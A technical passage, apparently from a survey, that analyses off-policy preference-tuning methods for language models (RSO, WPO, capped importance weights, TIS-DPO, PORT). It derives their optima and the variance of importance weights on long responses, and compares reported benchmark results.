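Liu and colleagues argue that a maximum likelihood estimate of $\pi^*$ needs pairs sampled from $\pi^*$, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, repeats the argument. It mixes up two estimation problems. A model fitted to the responses themselves, by maximising $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, ends up at whatever distribution supplied them, so they would have to come from $\pi^*$. DPO fits the labels. If the sampler draws the pair $a, b$ with probability $m(a,b)$, the log-likelihood of a labelled pair is

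$$\log m(a,b) + \log P(a \succ b).$$

Only the second term contains the policy, so DPO is maximum likelihood estimation no matter which fixed sampler produced the responses. The RSO paper itself notes that the preference formula "does not depend on the distribution" of the two responses.

RSO's best settings don't follow the argument either. The sampler worked best with $\beta = 0.5$ and the loss with $\beta = 0.05$, so the candidates approximate $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r}$, while the target of the loss under Bradley-Terry labels is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{20r}$.

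So why did RSO help? Better responses in the pairs are probably a large part of it. Liu and colleagues also ran a knockout tournament among all 64 ordinary samples, in which winners go on to meet other winners. The trained model's win rate on summaries was 71.1%, compared with 68.8% when each sample appeared in only one pair and 71.9% for RSO. The tournament makes no attempt to match $\pi^*$, yet it recovers about three quarters of the gain. (It also uses 63 pairs per prompt where RSO uses four, so the comparison isn't clean.)

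Other explanations fit the same numbers. A 770-million-parameter policy can't fit every reward gap, and training on pairs near the optimum makes it fit the gaps that matter for its own output. Chen and colleagues also prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that changing the sampler changes DPO's optimum if the preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry. RSO's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

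### WPO: weighting pairs by the current policy

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment. Let the current policy write pairs of responses forever, and keep a pair only if the stored dataset contains it and so supplies a label. Each stored pair then turns up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. WPO (weighted preference optimization) puts this product into the loss as a weight:

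$$L_{\text{WPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad w(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Training sends no gradient through the weights.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that a proper importance weight is $\pi_\theta/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the data. WPO leaves out the denominator, so its weights are correct only if $\mu$ is uniform. Zhou and colleagues' derivation is valid for a fixed dataset, but $\mu$ also affects which responses enter the dataset. Averaged over possible datasets, WPO in effect samples responses in proportion to $\mu\,\pi_\theta$. If the data come from the reference policy and the current policy equals $\pi^*$, C has an effective share of 8%, compared with 25% under on-policy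 sampling.

Under Bradley-Terry, a flexible model reaches the same minimiser with either weight, because the weight is the same whichever response won and so cancels from the ordered-pair ratio. For the same reason, WPO can't correct the bias from assumed negatives. Correcting it would require a weight on the negative alone, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)/q(y_l)$, which serves the same purpose as the logQ correction.

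The probability of a long response is far too small and variable to use directly, so in practice WPO takes a geometric mean over the response's $n$ tokens:

$$w(y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_t}{\bar p_t}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the policy's probability for token $t$. The denominator $\bar p_t$ is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. Dividing by $\bar p_t$ keeps the weights of the policy's own responses close to 1, even for prompts with many plausible continuations.

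Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with standard deviations over five seeds.

| Training pairs | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, WPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From other models | 20.6 ± 0.7 | 24.4 ± 1.4 | 28.2 ± 0.5 | 33.8 ± 1.3 |
| From the starting model and GPT-4 Turbo | 37.9 ± 1.2 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 45.8 ± 1.3 |

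The weights add 2 to 6 points, while better data adds about 16 points to DPO. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighting doesn't close the gap to on-policy training. Removing the denominator lowered Mistral's score from 24.4% to 22.0%. Weighting also raised KTO from 14.9% to 21.1% and IPO from 25.0% to 29.4%, but SimPO only from 21.5% to 21.9%.

They then tried weighting one side of each pair. Weighting only the dispreferred response did about as well as weighting both, and weighting only the preferred one mostly did worse than DPO. They conclude that dispreferred responses are the ones that should be on-policy. A change in the minimiser may also contribute, because a one-sided weight doesn't cancel. Take two responses of $n$ tokens with equal reference probabilities, and let $\delta$ be the gap between their log probabilities. Leaving out the denominator above, a weight on the dispreferred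 response multiplies the data odds by $e^{-\delta/n}$. Training then balances at

$$\beta\delta = \log(\text{odds}) - \frac{\delta}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = \frac{\log(\text{odds})}{\beta + 1/n}.$$

Weighting the preferred response changes the denominator to $\beta - 1/n$. For WPO's $\beta = 0.01$ and $n = 200$ tokens, the effective $\beta$ is 0.015 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. At 100 tokens or fewer, weighting the preferred response leaves no stable balance.

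Later tests of WPO are mixed. Ackermann and colleagues write that it consistently improves on DPO, but it leads in only three of the six settings in their table. On summaries from a one-billion-parameter model, its win rate was 47.0% against DPO's 43.7%, while on a chatbot task with Qwen 2.5 it was 64.5% against 67.6%. In the 2026 text-to-speech study with human recordings as positives, Vu and colleagues measured a word error rate of 4.81% for WPO at $\beta = 0.1$, slightly worse than DPO's and about a point worse than the untrained model's. At $\beta = 0.01$ it was 25.57%, about four points better than DPO's. The negatives in that study are assumed, so a symmetric weight leaves DPO's over-concentrated minimiser unchanged.

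### Why exact weights break down on long text

The exact weight of a response is a product of token ratios,

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions is $\chi^2$ after every prefix. Given the prefix, $\rho_t^2$ then averages $1 + \chi^2$. Averaging over the last token, then the one before it, and so on, gives

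$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2] = (1 + \chi^2)^T.$$

Since $W$ averages 1, this is the factor $\kappa$ from the opening section, and $N$ weighted responses are worth about $N/\kappa$ responses from the target policy.

| Tokens | κ at 0.01 per token | κ at 0.05 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 130 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

A divergence of 0.05 is modest, the same as shifting the odds between two equally likely tokens to about 61:39. Yet at 200 tokens, the predicted effective sample size of 10,000 responses is only 0.6. A measured effective sample size can't fall below 1, so in practice one response carries nearly all the weight. A preference pair multiplies two such weights, which squares $\kappa$ to about 300 million.

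The log of the weight is a sum of many small terms, so it is roughly normally distributed. At $\kappa = 17{,}000$, the median weight is 0.008 and the mean is 1, and only about 6% of responses exceed the mean. *VESPO* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning on language models, calls exact weights impractical for this reason. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) says that the weights can span several orders of magnitude on long agent transcripts.

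Each item in a recommender's catalogue has a single weight, $1/q$. A niche video's weight may be a hundred times a hit's, but mixing in uniform negatives limits it. RSO likewise gives each response a single weight, $e^{r/\beta}$, whose range depends on the rewards and $\beta$, whatever the response's length. Length becomes a problem when the target is a trained policy, because the weight is then a product of one probability ratio per token, and the policy has shifted a little at every token, including in ways unrelated to reward.

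### Normalised and flattened weights

Length normalisation raises the weight to the power $1/T$, which brings $\kappa$ down to about 1.0002 in the 200-token example. This removes practically all the variance but also the correction, since the weighted data have nearly the same distribution as the unweighted data.

*VESPO* points to a further bias, which comes from normalising weights by length. If the log ratio averages 0.05 per token, the exact weight is 2.7 for a 20-token response and 22,000 for a 200-token one, but the length-normalised weight is 1.05 for both. WPO's weights vary more because they are probabilities instead of ratios. Even so, if two 200-token responses have typical token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the first is $7 \times 10^{15}$ times as probable as the second but gets only 1.2 times the weight.

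Ackermann and colleagues flatten their weights with a fixed exponent. They aim to reduce *over-optimisation*, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. This happens because the reward model was trained on the starting policy's responses and becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from them. They retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, weighted towards the current policy, and then continue reinforcement learning. Under Bradley-Terry, a flexible reward model wouldn't need this correction, so their argument applies only when the reward model can't represent the true reward everywhere.

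On summaries from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 62.9% with standard reinforcement learning to 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two. The weights probably contributed little to this increase. The method limits each ratio to 10 by mixing the current policy into the denominator, then raises it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore 1.002, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still gets a weight of 0.90.

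The method also moves the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy at each retraining. In a single-seed ablation, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and one weighted retraining brought it to 68.6%.

### Capped weights against over-optimisation

DPO and IPO also over-optimise, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace this to the penalty hidden in the loss. Let $\rho$ be the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. Near the start of training, DPO's loss for a pair is approximately

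$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The middle term widens the gap, and the last term, which is squared, limits it. When the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. When the pairs are stored, the squared term constrains only the stored responses, which is the same weakness that Guo and colleagues found.

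Nguyen and colleagues therefore multiply each pair's loss by a capped importance weight:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\; \epsilon\right).$$

(The paper's formula prints a maximum, but its text describes a cap.) Without the cap, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs from the current policy. The best cap in the paper's tests was $\epsilon = e \approx 2.7$. For a single response with $\kappa = 17{,}000$ and roughly normal log weights, this cap would cut $\kappa$ to about 9. It would also lower the average weight from 1 to 0.19, and all of the lost weight would come from the responses that the current policy favours most strongly.

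They trained Llama 3.2 3B on summaries that a stronger reward model had labelled. At $\beta = 0.01$, most of the competing methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the first pass through the data and then got worse. The weighted version kept improving or levelled off, and its KL divergence stopped at about 30. On other tasks the gains over DPO were smaller:

| Method | Anthropic dialogue, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-bench |
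|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1 ± 0.6 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| χPO (a stronger penalty) | 67.2 ± 1.4 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| Capped importance weights | 74.0 ± 0.9 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

The benefit probably comes more from stopping early than from imitating on-policy data. DPO often makes both responses in a pair less probable. If each falls to $e^{-5}$ of its reference probability, the pair's weight is about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no effect on training. Nguyen and colleagues observed this fall in the average ratio and describe the effect as implicit early stopping. Capping the weights doesn't prevent it, because a cap limits only large weights.

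### Token-level weights and TIS-DPO

Many reinforcement learning methods for language models weight each token's gradient by its own ratio $\rho_t$. With these weights, $\kappa$ is only 1.05 in the example above. But as *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains, a token ratio corrects the choice of the next token while the text before it still comes from the old policy. The resulting error grows with the drift over the whole response. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* describes the same estimator as unbiased for a different objective.

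*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) instead multiplies the ratios up to and including the current token. This also corrects for the preceding text, with lower variance than the full product. Averaged over 200 positions in the example, $\kappa$ would still be about 1,800, so Zhang clips the ratios, with limits that widen as the square root of the position. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) applies rejection sampling, which RSO uses on whole responses, to single tokens. Accepted tokens are treated as on-policy and get a weight of 1, while the rest keep their ratios.

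DPO can't use these weights directly, because its logistic function takes the log ratio of the whole response. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, put token weights inside that log ratio, so a response's implicit reward becomes

$$\beta \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = e^{\pm c_t}.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the log ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy at token $t$. The exponent $c_t$ is the log ratio of two other models, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, at the same token, clamped between $-0.5$ and 1.5. In the best version, $\pi^+$ is a model trained with DPO and $\pi^-$ is one trained with the labels swapped. The sign in front of $c_t$ is positive for preferred responses and negative for dispreferred ones. The clamp keeps the weights between 0.6 and 4.5 for preferred tokens and between 0.2 and 1.6 for dispreferred ones.

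These weights target an ideal dataset in which every token has the same expected reward, rather than imitating the current policy as their name suggests. They also change the optimum. In the paper's derivation, the penalty at token $t$ is $w_t\beta$, so if two tokens have the same token-level value, the one with the larger weight ends up closer to the reference policy, even though its first updates are larger.

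On PKU-SafeRLHF, a Llama 2 7B model gave safe answers 96.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for DPO and 74.9% with all weights equal, while its helpfulness score hardly changed. Building $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ from prompts alone gave only 75.9%, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the estimated weights. Random weights gave 21%, but Liu and colleagues describe drawing them between $-0.5$ and 1.5. Taken literally, that range would make a quarter of the weights negative, and those would push tokens in the wrong direction.

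*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses token weights to counter wrong labels without the extra models. At each position, it compares how highly the policy ranks the two responses' tokens, and it suppresses positions where the dispreferred token ranks unusually high. It treats these high-scoring negatives as likely labelling errors, whereas MC-PO would select them for training. It splits the gradient bias into a part caused by wrong labels and a part added by the reweighting. The bound on the added part grows with the KL divergence between the weighted and original data, so weights that remove more label noise can also introduce more bias.
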